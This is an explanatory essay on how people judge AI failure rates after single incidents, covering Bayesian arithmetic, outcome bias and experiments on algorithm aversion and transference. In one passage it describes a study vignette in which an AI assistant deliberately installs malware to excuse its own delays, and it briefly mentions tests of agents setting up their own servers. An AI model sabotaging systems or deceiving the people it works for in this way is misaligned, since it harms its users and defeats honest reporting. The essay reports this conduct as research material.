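A player who draws a red card learns something about the mystery deck, but would learn nothing about an ordinary deck they had already counted. For most readers, the stated failure rate is like a description of a deck that someone else counted. They can learn from the outcomes, including whether the rate was stated honestly.

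A surgeon's decision about one patient has one outcome, which could easily have been good, whereas releasing an AI assistant leads to so many conversations that one bad case is little evidence of whether the developer was careful. The details of the failure may be more informative, for instance if ordinary testing should have caught it.

If the developer publishes its test results and internal warnings, outsiders can judge the release on what the developer knew, and they should then stop counting the outcome against it. Policymakers therefore have a good reason to ask for those documents after an incident. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. They also remark that people seldom investigate decisions that turned out well, so a reckless release that happened to hurt nobody would probably escape such a review.

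### From a higher probability to blame

Outcome bias can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. Kneer and Skoczeń studied what happens when the outcome also changes people's view of the odds. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden storm floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

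The 169 people in the first experiment read one ending each. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, that the farmer had been more negligent, and that she deserved more blame and punishment. The answers fit a chain in which the deaths make the flood seem more foreseeable, which makes the farmer seem negligent, which makes her seem blameworthy. But about two-thirds of the effect on punishment didn't pass through probability or negligence, so people seem to want more punishment for worse results regardless of the odds.

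Kneer and Skoczeń then showed 84 people both endings side by side. About 80% rated the chance of a flood the same for both farmers, to within five points out of 100. Most people therefore don't believe an outcome should change the earlier probability, which supports calling the effect a bias. Only about half gave the two farmers the same punishment.

They also tried three ways to reduce the effect. The table gives the difference between the two endings in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

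| What participants did or learned | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending only | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Learned that an expert put the chance at 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 (not clearly above zero) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

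Making an estimate in advance helped only a little. Considering both endings helped much more, and so did an expert's court testimony that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. A second set of experiments, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, gave broadly the same results. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and they judged one person's carelessness, not a company's product.

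When participants saw the expert's 5% figure, those who read about the deaths rated the chance of a flood about the same as those who read that nothing had happened. More than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%, so many didn't fully accept the figure, but the deaths no longer noticeably raised their ratings. This doesn't fit well with a strong outcome orientation, which would lead people to say that the deaths had proved the 5% wrong. Because the expert's figure resembles a stated failure rate, the result looks encouraging for developers.

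The timing may explain the difference. The expert spoke after the flood, so nobody could take the 5% as a prediction that there would be no flood. A developer publishes its rate before anything goes wrong, so readers can treat it as a promise and take the hospital story as evidence that the promise was broken. The developer also has a product to sell, while the expert had no interest in defending the kitchens. An independent evaluator who restated the failure rate after the incident would be closer to the expert in the experiment, and might do more to keep readers from deciding that the failure had been likely all along.

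## Calculation: how much one incident says about a failure rate

People in the experiments gave a lot of weight to a single outcome. Whether that was a bias depends on how much weight the outcome deserved, which varies widely for AI failures. Depending mostly on exposure, one incident can be almost worthless as evidence about a stated failure rate, strong evidence for it, or stronger evidence against it than a dry day is against a 70% forecast of rain.

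### One incident under two failure rates

Suppose a developer states a rate of one serious failure per million uses, and a critic thinks the true rate is ten per million. To see which rate an incident supports, a reader can calculate the incident's probability under each rate and divide one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the incident doesn't favor either rate.

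The Poisson distribution supplies the probabilities, on the assumption that failures are independent and happen at a constant rate. Multiplying the rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, m. The probability of exactly k failures is then

P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

The probability of no failures is therefore e⁻ᵐ, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. After 2 million uses, m is 2 at the developer's rate and 20 at the critic's. In a pilot of 10,000 uses, m is 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

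| What the reader learns | Probability at 1 per million | Probability at 10 per million | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident in 2 million uses | 0.865 | Nearly 1 | 1.2 to 1 for the critic |
| Exactly one incident in 2 million uses | 0.271 | 0.00000004 | 6.6 million to 1 for the developer |
| At least one incident in 10,000 uses | 0.010 | 0.095 | 9.6 to 1 for the critic |
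| No incident in 10,000 uses | 0.990 | 0.905 | 1.1 to 1 for the developer |

Most newspaper readers know only that a widely used assistant has failed at least once. At least one failure in 2 million uses was likely at either rate, so the news is very weak evidence for the critic's claim. With 50 million conversations a week, as in the hospital story, the likelihood ratio is indistinguishable from 1.

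A reader who also knows that there was only one incident in the 2 million uses has learned far more. The critic's rate implies about 20 incidents, and a count of one would be extremely unlikely under that rate. An outcome-oriented reader would still say that the incident had proved the developer wrong. The figure of 6.6 million to 1 shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that failures are independent, and clustering would shrink it a great deal. But the evidence would still favor the developer unless the clustering were extreme.

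An incident in the pilot was unlikely at either rate, but almost ten times more likely at the critic's rate than at the developer's. A pilot with no incidents supports the developer's rate only slightly. In a small pilot, an incident is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result, but someone who judges a rate by one result treats the two as equally informative, taking a clean pilot to mean the rate is right and an incident to mean it is wrong.

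For exactly one incident in n uses, the ratio in the critic's favor is 10 × e^(−0.000009n), which falls to 1 at about 256,000 uses. A single incident supports the critic if there were fewer uses than that, and the developer if there were more.

A single missed weather forecast is weaker evidence than the pilot incident. A dry day has a probability of 0.3 if the chance of rain was 70%, and 0.7 if it was 30%, so it favors the lower chance by 2.3 to 1. Even a forecast that was certain of a dry day would be favored by only 3.3 to 1, because the 70% forecast already gave a dry day a 30% chance. A stated failure rate of one in a million gives an incident in a small pilot almost no chance, so the incident can favor a higher rate by much more. It would take between two and three dry days in a row, each after a 70% forecast of rain, to match the pilot incident as evidence. People who react more strongly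 to an AI failure than to a missed forecast are therefore sometimes right to do so.

How confident a reader should be after one event depends on both the likelihood ratio and how confident they were before it. Someone who was 95% sure that the developer's rate was right and the critic's wrong (odds of 19 to 1) should be about 67% sure after the pilot incident. Someone who was 95% sure that the 70% forecast was right and the 30% one wrong should still be about 90% sure after the dry day.

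### Failures that nobody reports

The millions-to-one result in the developer's favor requires a complete count of failures, which the public rarely has. If only a tenth of serious failures become public, the expected number of public incidents after 2 million uses is 0.2 at the developer's rate and 2 at the critic's. The probability of exactly one public incident is 0.16 at the developer's rate and 0.27 at the critic's, so a single public incident favors the critic's rate by 1.7 to 1.

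The evidence changes sides at a reporting share of about 13%. For a week of 50 million conversations, the threshold is about 0.5%. If more than one in 200 serious failures reached the public, a week with a single public incident would support the developer's rate over one ten times higher, while a smaller share would support the critic. To learn anything from the incident, a policymaker has to ask both how many uses there were and how likely people were to hear about a failure.

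The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying a model's measured failure probability by its expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation for three definitions of failure. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while another, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore makes a large difference to GPT-OSS's rate and almost none to Gemma's. An incident counts against a stated rate only if the developer included that kind of event in the rate.

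### How many uses the stated rate rests on

So far, the developer and the critic have each had an exact rate in mind. In practice, failure rates are estimates, and one incident should change an estimate based on little evidence more than one based on a lot.

Statisticians often handle this with a gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is. Its two parameters work like an earlier record of a failures in b uses, and its average is a/b. If k failures then occur in n further uses, the new average is

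(a + k) / (b + n)

Two developers could both state a failure rate of one per million uses, the first after seeing one failure in 1 million uses and the second after seeing ten in 10 million. Each then has one more failure in the next 10,000 uses. The first developer's estimate almost doubles, to 2 failures in 1.01 million uses, or 1.98 per million. The second's rises only to 11 in 10.01 million, or 1.10 per million.

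A headline saying that an AI product's estimated failure rate had doubled after one incident could therefore be correct, but the doubling would reflect how little the developer knew beforehand. By a standard calculation, one failure in 1 million uses is compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 per million, and ten in 10 million with a rate from 0.5 to 1.8. Readers can't see this difference if both developers publish only "one in a million". The estimate also depends on the timing of the incident. If the first developer had only one more incident in its next 2 million uses, its estimate would have fallen to 0.67 per million.

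Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. A training example from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, estimates how often a reactor loses its outside power supply. The starting estimate for the industry is equivalent to 1.58 events in 43.96 years, or one every 28 years. A plant that then has one event in 9.2 years gets a new estimate of one every 21 years. The plant's own record alone would give a rate of one every nine years.

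Tests of AI models often rest on small counts. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of errors by open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reports them as errors per million queries. At a severity the paper calls catastrophic, the rates run from about 3,000 per million for the best models to about 63,000 for the worst. But the test set has only about 4,000 queries, so 3,000 per million is about a dozen errors, and the true rate could plausibly be half the reported one or nearly twice it. A test of that size is far too small to confirm a rate of one per million.

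### What a period without incidents shows

If n uses pass without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a rate of 3/n, the expected number of failures is 3 and the probability of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. The rule works when n is more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or no complications in their series of operations.

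A pilot of 10,000 uses with no failures is compatible with up to 300 failures per million, which is 300 times the developer's stated rate of one per million. Supporting the stated rate would take 3 million uses without a failure. An assistant that did fail once per million would pass that test only 5% of the time, because it would average three failures. The assistant in the hospital story has 3 million conversations in about ten hours. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that because of this difference in scale, behavior that developers never see in testing is likely to become prominent once the public starts using a model.

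The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

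The hypothetical fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. According to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, the robotaxi company Waymo drove 20.9 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix alone in 2024, up from 74,000 in 2020. The statistical requirements haven't changed, but public use now provides the miles that developers could not get from testing.

Evidence from outside the road tests can also reduce the test mileage needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let an assessor start with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a separate emergency-stop system. They assume the worst case consistent with this belief. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a death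 to be 95% sure that the cars are as safe as human drivers, compared with 476 million for one who starts with 10% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that blames bad luck for the first death involving its cars, with no sign of a design fault. By their method, a death after the 69 million miles would leave the company needing about 1.5 billion more without another to restore the same claim. The number is so large because, in the worst case they consider, cars as safe as the assessor hoped would be almost perfect. A death would then be nearly impossible, so when one happens it is strong evidence that the cars are less safe than hoped. Under less pessimistic assumptions the death is weaker evidence, so two careful assessors can disagree sharply about one incident without either misreading a probability.

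Assuming the worst can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening test for a metabolic disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. After about 13,000 correct negative results, the first baby to test positive was the daughter of one of the paper's authors. Her parents needed the test's false-positive rate to know how worried to be. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000, which would mean she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With the paper's best estimate of 1 in 14,000, her chance was 5.3%. The upper bound seems cautious, but it made the disorder look about a third as likely as the best estimate did.

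The equivalent mistake with an AI model would be to publish the upper bound from a pilot with no failures, 300 per million, as if it were the expected failure rate. If the model then failed 100 times per million, it would seem to be doing better than the published rate, and nobody would investigate.

Official guidance on drug safety uses the rule of three in a related way, for side effects that the trials missed but doctors later reported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under this guidance, companies should base the frequency on the number of patients in the trials rather than on voluntary reports. The trial-based estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is, but an estimate based on reports would depend on how many doctors sent one in.

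For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a clean record is even harder to interpret. Developers test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, by starting it at each stage and checking whether it gets any further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that failed all ten attempts at each stage of a four-stage task, and calculates how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

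### When one incident is decisive

A single incident is enough to refute a claim of "never". If a developer says that its assistant never gives dosage advice, the probability of such advice under that claim is zero, so one genuine example proves the claim false. Outcome-oriented people reason the same way, and their only mistake is treating "one in a million" as "never".

An incident can also reveal a defect that every copy of a model shares. One surgeon's mistake is little evidence about a hospital's other surgeons, but an AI developer serves the same model to everyone. Suppose that engineers ask the assistant the question from the hospital story 100 times and it recommends the double dose 90 times, and that one conversation in 100,000 includes a question like this. Out of 50 million conversations a week, about 500 would include such a question and about 450 of those would result in dangerous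 advice, while the stated rate allows for only 50 serious failures of all kinds. The incident and the 100 tests would be enough to show that the stated rate is far too low.

If only one conversation in 10 million included the question, the defect would cause four or five failures a week, and the stated rate could still be correct. Even then, the incident would establish what happens to people who ask that question, and a reader with a heart condition has good reason to care more about that than about the average failure rate.

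Shared defects also undermine calculations that treat failures as independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-step example, which can be read as giving each step a 1% chance of success. If the steps are independent, an agent that tries each once will complete both about once in 10,000 runs. If a single hidden condition decides both, it will complete both about once in 100. Testing each step separately would give the same average result in either case.

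The third kind of decisive incident is a failure under conditions that the tests didn't cover. If a developer measured an assistant's failure rate on short conversations in English, and the assistant gives the dangerous advice four hours into a conversation in Tagalog, the stated rate never applied to that case. The incident shows that the reference class was too narrow and that nobody knows the failure rate outside it, though it doesn't make the measured rate wrong.

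Even a small doubt about whether old tests apply to new conditions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven its 69 million miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if only 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply when a company replaces the car's software with a version it believes is no worse. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a stated rate may rest largely on evidence from a model that people no longer use.

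### Signal value and caution

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, argued that the number of victims is a poor guide to how strongly people react to an accident. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power. Slovic argued that accidents in unfamiliar technology have signal value, which experts will miss if they count only deaths.

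The gamma calculation gives one reason to think such reactions can be sensible. An unfamiliar technology has little past experience to outweigh a new event, so one accident should change the estimate a lot, as it did for the developer whose rate was based on only 1 million uses. How well this applies to AI depends on the product. An assistant that has had billions of conversations may feel unfamiliar, but its developer has a great deal of data on ordinary use. There is almost no such data for an agent that a company has just connected to its payment system, so an early accident there deserves close attention.

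People can also react strongly to an accident that contains little new information. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. It proposes that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can increase or reduce the public response. A strong reaction is therefore weak evidence that an accident contained much new information.

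A person can act cautiously without changing their mind about the rate. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that the assistant with 50 million weekly conversations has one serious failure per million, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has ten per million. The expected number of serious failures is then 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 500, or 72.5 a week, which is 45% more than the 50 expected if the developer is right. A short pause to investigate might therefore be worthwhile, even though the regulator still thinks the developer is probably right. A regulator can likewise suspend a service after one crash, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, without first deciding that the published crash rate is false, so you can't tell from the suspension alone what the regulator believes.

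Caution can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* models a future in which self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are just 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and spread slowly, and by 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In that scenario, the cars would still kill many people in their early years. Halting them after each vivid death would prevent some of those deaths but delay the larger saving. Whether a pause is wise depends on what people would use in the meantime, which the likelihood ratio doesn't measure.

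### Judging forecasters only after disasters

All these calculations assume that the reader has an incident and a count of uses. In practice, people tend to look at a failure rate only after something has gone wrong, which makes even a perfectly accurate rate look bad. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a simulation. One forecaster knows everything knowable in advance about each outcome. Another, the "extremist", has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, on a scale where most outcomes fall between −2 and 2.

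Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster was off by an average of 0.64 and the extremist by 2.51. When Lerch and colleagues looked only at the highest 5% of outcomes, which might stand for the worst floods or the deepest recessions, the perfect forecaster was off by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16. Anyone who checked the forecasts only after an extreme event would have preferred the extremist, who exaggerated every time.

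The dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme outcomes. Serious failures of an AI assistant seem hard to predict, since a developer who knows roughly how many will occur next week usually can't say in which conversations.

Forecasters can be punished when people judge them this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official over the failure to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists eventually won their appeals. The official's conviction stood, but an appeal court cut his sentence to two years.

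The remedy is to group cases by their forecast and then check the outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with a supermarket's sales forecasts. If the manager checks only the items that sold nothing that day, every forecast will turn out to be too high, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. But if the manager checks all the items with a forecast of five sales and finds that they sold five on average, the forecasts are sound.

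For AI, this means starting with every product that has a stated failure rate of one per million, including those that never made the news. Suppose there are 1,000 such products, each in a pilot of 10,000 uses, and every stated rate is exactly right. About ten of the pilots will have an incident. A journalist who looks into those ten will find that each product failed at least 100 times as often as its developer said. Across all 1,000 pilots, there will be about ten failures in 10 million uses, which matches the stated rate of one per million.

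A critic who calls every AI product unsafe will seem to have been right about all ten. Tichy describes the same incentive for economists to predict a financial crisis every year, since nobody checks their predictions in good years and a crisis makes them famous. A developer that expected outsiders to check its stated failure rate only after an incident would also benefit from stating a rate so high that no incident could embarrass it. But developers also have a commercial reason to state a low rate, since a high one may put off customers long before anything goes wrong.

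An incident in the news is still some evidence about a developer's stated failure rate. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 developers had understated their rates tenfold. Their pilots would produce about nine or ten incidents, and those of the 900 honest developers would produce about nine. Roughly half of the products in the news would then have a false stated rate, compared with a tenth of all products. An incident would be a good reason to look more closely at that developer's figures, even though the developer would be about as likely as not to be honest.

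## Experiments on how people generalize from an AI failure

A reader can believe a developer's stated failure rate and still decide, after one incident, that the assistant is unsafe. Researchers have studied this judgment by showing people an AI failure and asking what they now expect from the same system or from others. Most of these experiments don't give participants a failure rate. If participants in those experiments lose confidence, it can't be because they misread a stated rate as a prediction that turned out wrong.

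### After the first mistakes

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion". Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Transference* that people in those experiments had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they didn't know how well either performed. After seeing their adviser make mistakes, they gave up on an algorithm more readily than on a person. The algorithms were simple and predated ChatGPT by seven years. Longoni and colleagues also cite a similar finding from as early as 2002.

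Müller (2025) studied how people's opinions of an AI change as its mistakes add up in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. Thirty-three people in Dresden watched sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with a red highlight on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. There was no real AI, and Müller placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI's performance on each sequence from 0 to 100.

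Participants gave an average rating of 95 when the AI missed nobody and 69 when it missed someone in two of the ten images. The rating fell to about 56 when the AI missed someone in three images, and it stayed there even when the AI missed people in all ten. Two more experiments, each with 33 new participants, showed a similar pattern.

This resembles the hit-or-miss judgments that Teigen and colleagues found with flood forecasts, but there are other possible explanations. The sequences with three misses showed different scenes from those with ten. Participants might also reason that a train could already have hit a person it failed to detect for three images, so seven more misses would hardly matter.

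Participants considered harm when they rated the AI. They gave it 36 when it missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks. Müller had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger, so the ratings were unfair as judgments of detection, though they make sense as judgments of safety. People reading about a hospital patient will probably also care more about the harm a mistake could cause than about how the developer defined the task.

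A few bad images also pulled down the rating of a whole sequence. When the AI missed people in plain sight, participants rated the sequence 54, although their ratings of its ten images averaged 69. Müller didn't test a single miss or state a failure rate, so the results don't show how one mistake in a long record would affect people's ratings.

A mistake can have these effects only if people know about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI assistant tried to persuade psychology students of right or wrong answers. The students gradually changed how much they relied on the assistant when they got feedback after each conversation, but kept relying on it about as much as before when they got none. Someone who takes bad medical advice and comes to no obvious harm also gets no feedback, and may first get some from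 a newspaper story.

People who learn about failures from their own use seem to be more forgiving. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants evaluated ways an AI agent can fail, and in 187 of the 365 evaluations they had experienced the failure themselves. They rated those failures as less severe than ones they thought plausible but had never experienced, and were more willing to delegate to an agent again. Part of this may be selection, since people who can't tolerate failures will stop using agents and experience fewer of them. But users also see the tasks that go well, unlike people who only read about a failure in a newspaper.

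### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung introduced the term "algorithmic transference" for people's tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. They tested it in 13 studies with 3,724 participants.

In the first study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her hours, and they dropped to 32. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, which is what really happened, and the other half read that a person had done it. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky would be to get such calculations wrong. Two more studies used stories about welfare payments in Britain and false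 accusations of fraud in Michigan.

| Story | Participants | Another algorithm will fail (1–7) | Another person will fail (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Universal Credit, Britain | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 |

The difference was about half a point each time, a small-to-medium effect, and was no smaller among people who work with technology. But participants who read about a person's failure also gave ratings above the midpoint of 4, meaning they expected the next official to get it wrong. Nobody in these studies rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure, so the studies don't measure how much the story itself led people to expect another one. Participants might already have thought that algorithms are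 worse at this work.

Study 3 by Longoni and colleagues, with 403 participants, provides a good answer to that last objection. Some participants also read that different contractors train the states' algorithms, which therefore have very little in common. Without this note, participants rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.28 and another person's at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, too close to tell apart. Participants who simply distrusted algorithms would still have rated them as more likely to fail, even with the note.

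Study 3 also makes transference look less like a bias. If two systems have nothing in common, a failure in one is little evidence about the other, and participants who read a note saying the algorithms were unrelated adjusted their answers. Those who didn't get the note had to guess how similar the algorithms were. They probably overestimated the similarity, because American agencies buy or build their systems separately. A reader who assumes two chatbots are similar could easily be right, since companies often build different products on the same underlying model.

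Study 2 measured this belief in sameness directly. Its 502 participants rated algorithms as more alike than people are (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failures. This evidence is weaker than Study 3's because participants rated similarity only after predicting the second failure, so they may have been justifying their predictions.

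Participants in Study 2 also placed the cause of the failure inside the algorithm more than inside the person, but this didn't help explain why they expected the next algorithm to fail. The search for causes that Konold described may therefore not lead people to judge AI in general from one failure. However, the questions about causes were an awkward fit for algorithms, since one asked whether an algorithm had worked from intrinsic or extrinsic motivation.

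Participants in Study 2 read that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, and then that "most" of the Michigan algorithm's calculations had been wrong. This long record of failure is clearly worse than the average, so even a participant who understood the rate perfectly would have rated the algorithm lower. The study therefore doesn't test how people judge a single incident against a stated rate such as one in a million.

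A failure also affected people's willingness to use a service, which is closer to calling it unsafe. In a study of 299 Americans, those who read about an algorithm's failure were less inclined to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who read about a person's failure. Both averages are on the "likely" side, so most people in either group would still have applied. Applicants would have needed the money, though, while someone choosing a chatbot can more easily go elsewhere.

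Two other results are relevant to how journalists and developers describe an incident. Participants no longer expected more failures when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. In another study, a scandal spread less from one company to another (4.21) than from one algorithm to another (5.14). A headline such as "AI gives patient dangerous advice" may therefore harm other developers more than one that names the company, although these studies did not compare headlines.

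Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in four further experiments, reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, that people generalize more from AI errors than from human errors. They give a different explanation, which is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This fits an earlier finding, mentioned by Longoni and colleagues, that when an algorithm can learn, people don't turn away from it after an error any more than they would from a person. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A rival developer could point out how its model differs if people think all AI is the same, but showing that the fault is gone would help more if they think AI never learns.

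### Wrongdoing by one AI

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people generalize from deliberate wrongdoing in the same way. Participants read about a made-up assistant at work that either downloaded ordinary software or installed malicious software on purpose, so that it could blame the damage for its own delays. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

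In Study 1, with 720 people, the wrongdoing raised the average rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. The same story about a human assistant raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance, so this study gives no clear evidence that people judge AI by a different standard.

The double standard in the paper's title comes from Study 2, which had 684 participants. The assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. Ezal's wrongdoing raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but barely changed the rating of humans in general (4.05 to 4.15) when Ezal was human.

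Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike and humans as varied. That may be right, but Study 2 changed several things at once, and people have much more experience of humans than of AI. Most people have met thousands of humans and have a settled opinion of them, so one bad human assistant should barely change it, just as one more failure made little difference to the developer with ten failures in 10 million uses. One bad AI assistant could change their opinion of AI more, because they have less experience to weigh it against. Study 1 was a fairer test because it compared two kinds of assistant.

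The spillover is still large, since a single invented AI with a strange name moved opinions of every AI by more than one point out of seven. But sabotage is stronger evidence of bad intentions than a wrong answer is of low ability, so the result may not apply to an assistant that gets a dose wrong.

### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

People expect tasks they find easy to be easy for an AI too, and tasks they find hard to be hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. A failure that a person would never have made therefore looks worse than other failures, because an AI that fails at something easy seems to have little ability at anything.

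An experiment in late 2023 compared ChatGPT 3.5's performance on 414 school mathematics problems with people's expectations of it. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people who took the same test, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants expected it to do worse on harder problems, giving it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

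Dreyfuss and Raux first asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve a hard problem. They then showed participants ChatGPT's right or wrong answer to a different problem, either easy or hard, and asked about the first problem again. Participants lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, although the two should count equally if ChatGPT's mistakes are unrelated to how hard problems are for humans.

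The paper estimates that participants marked ChatGPT down about 5 percentage points more for failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong than for failing one that 77% get wrong. When participants judged another person instead, the difference was about 11 points. They took human difficulty into account when judging the AI, but only about half as strongly as when judging a person.

The same experiment also suggests the outcome orientation. Participants put ChatGPT's chance of solving the problem at exactly 100% in 43% of their predictions about it, compared with 14% of their predictions about a person. Very few participants gave 100% for every problem, so they weren't answering carelessly. Many seem to have rounded a high probability up to "yes", much as Konold's students did with a 70% chance of rain. Any failure contradicts a "yes", even if no developer has stated a failure rate. Some participants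 may have chosen 100% for a simpler reason, such as thinking of ChatGPT as a calculator.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey usually gives useful answers, but it sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. They collected pairs of these failures that parents had rated as equally useless, but in which one mistake was more understandable than the other. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person could have misheard the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless but much stranger.

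About 450 current or expecting parents saw the understandable failures and about 450 saw the strange ones. They could then choose a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles. Among parents who saw understandable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it.

Much like newspaper readers, these parents saw failures picked out from a mostly good record. Both groups saw useless answers, so the parents were reacting to what the failure seemed to reveal about the chatbot, not simply counting failures. By the same logic, the hospital story will do more damage if the assistant's advice sounds absurd to a layperson than if a tired doctor might have given the same advice, even if the patient would end up in hospital either way.

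Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve math problems. People were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). Some participants saw a named AI that typed out its answers, while others saw a "black box" described in neutral terms. At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for every kind of problem, including those where people did better, compared with 15% of the black-box group.

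Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a less humanlike presentation weakens projection. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. They didn't try the black-box description on the parents, so we can only guess that it would soften the reaction to a strange mistake.

A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), mostly failed to find projection. 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its error rate and bid for the chance to use it, earning 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

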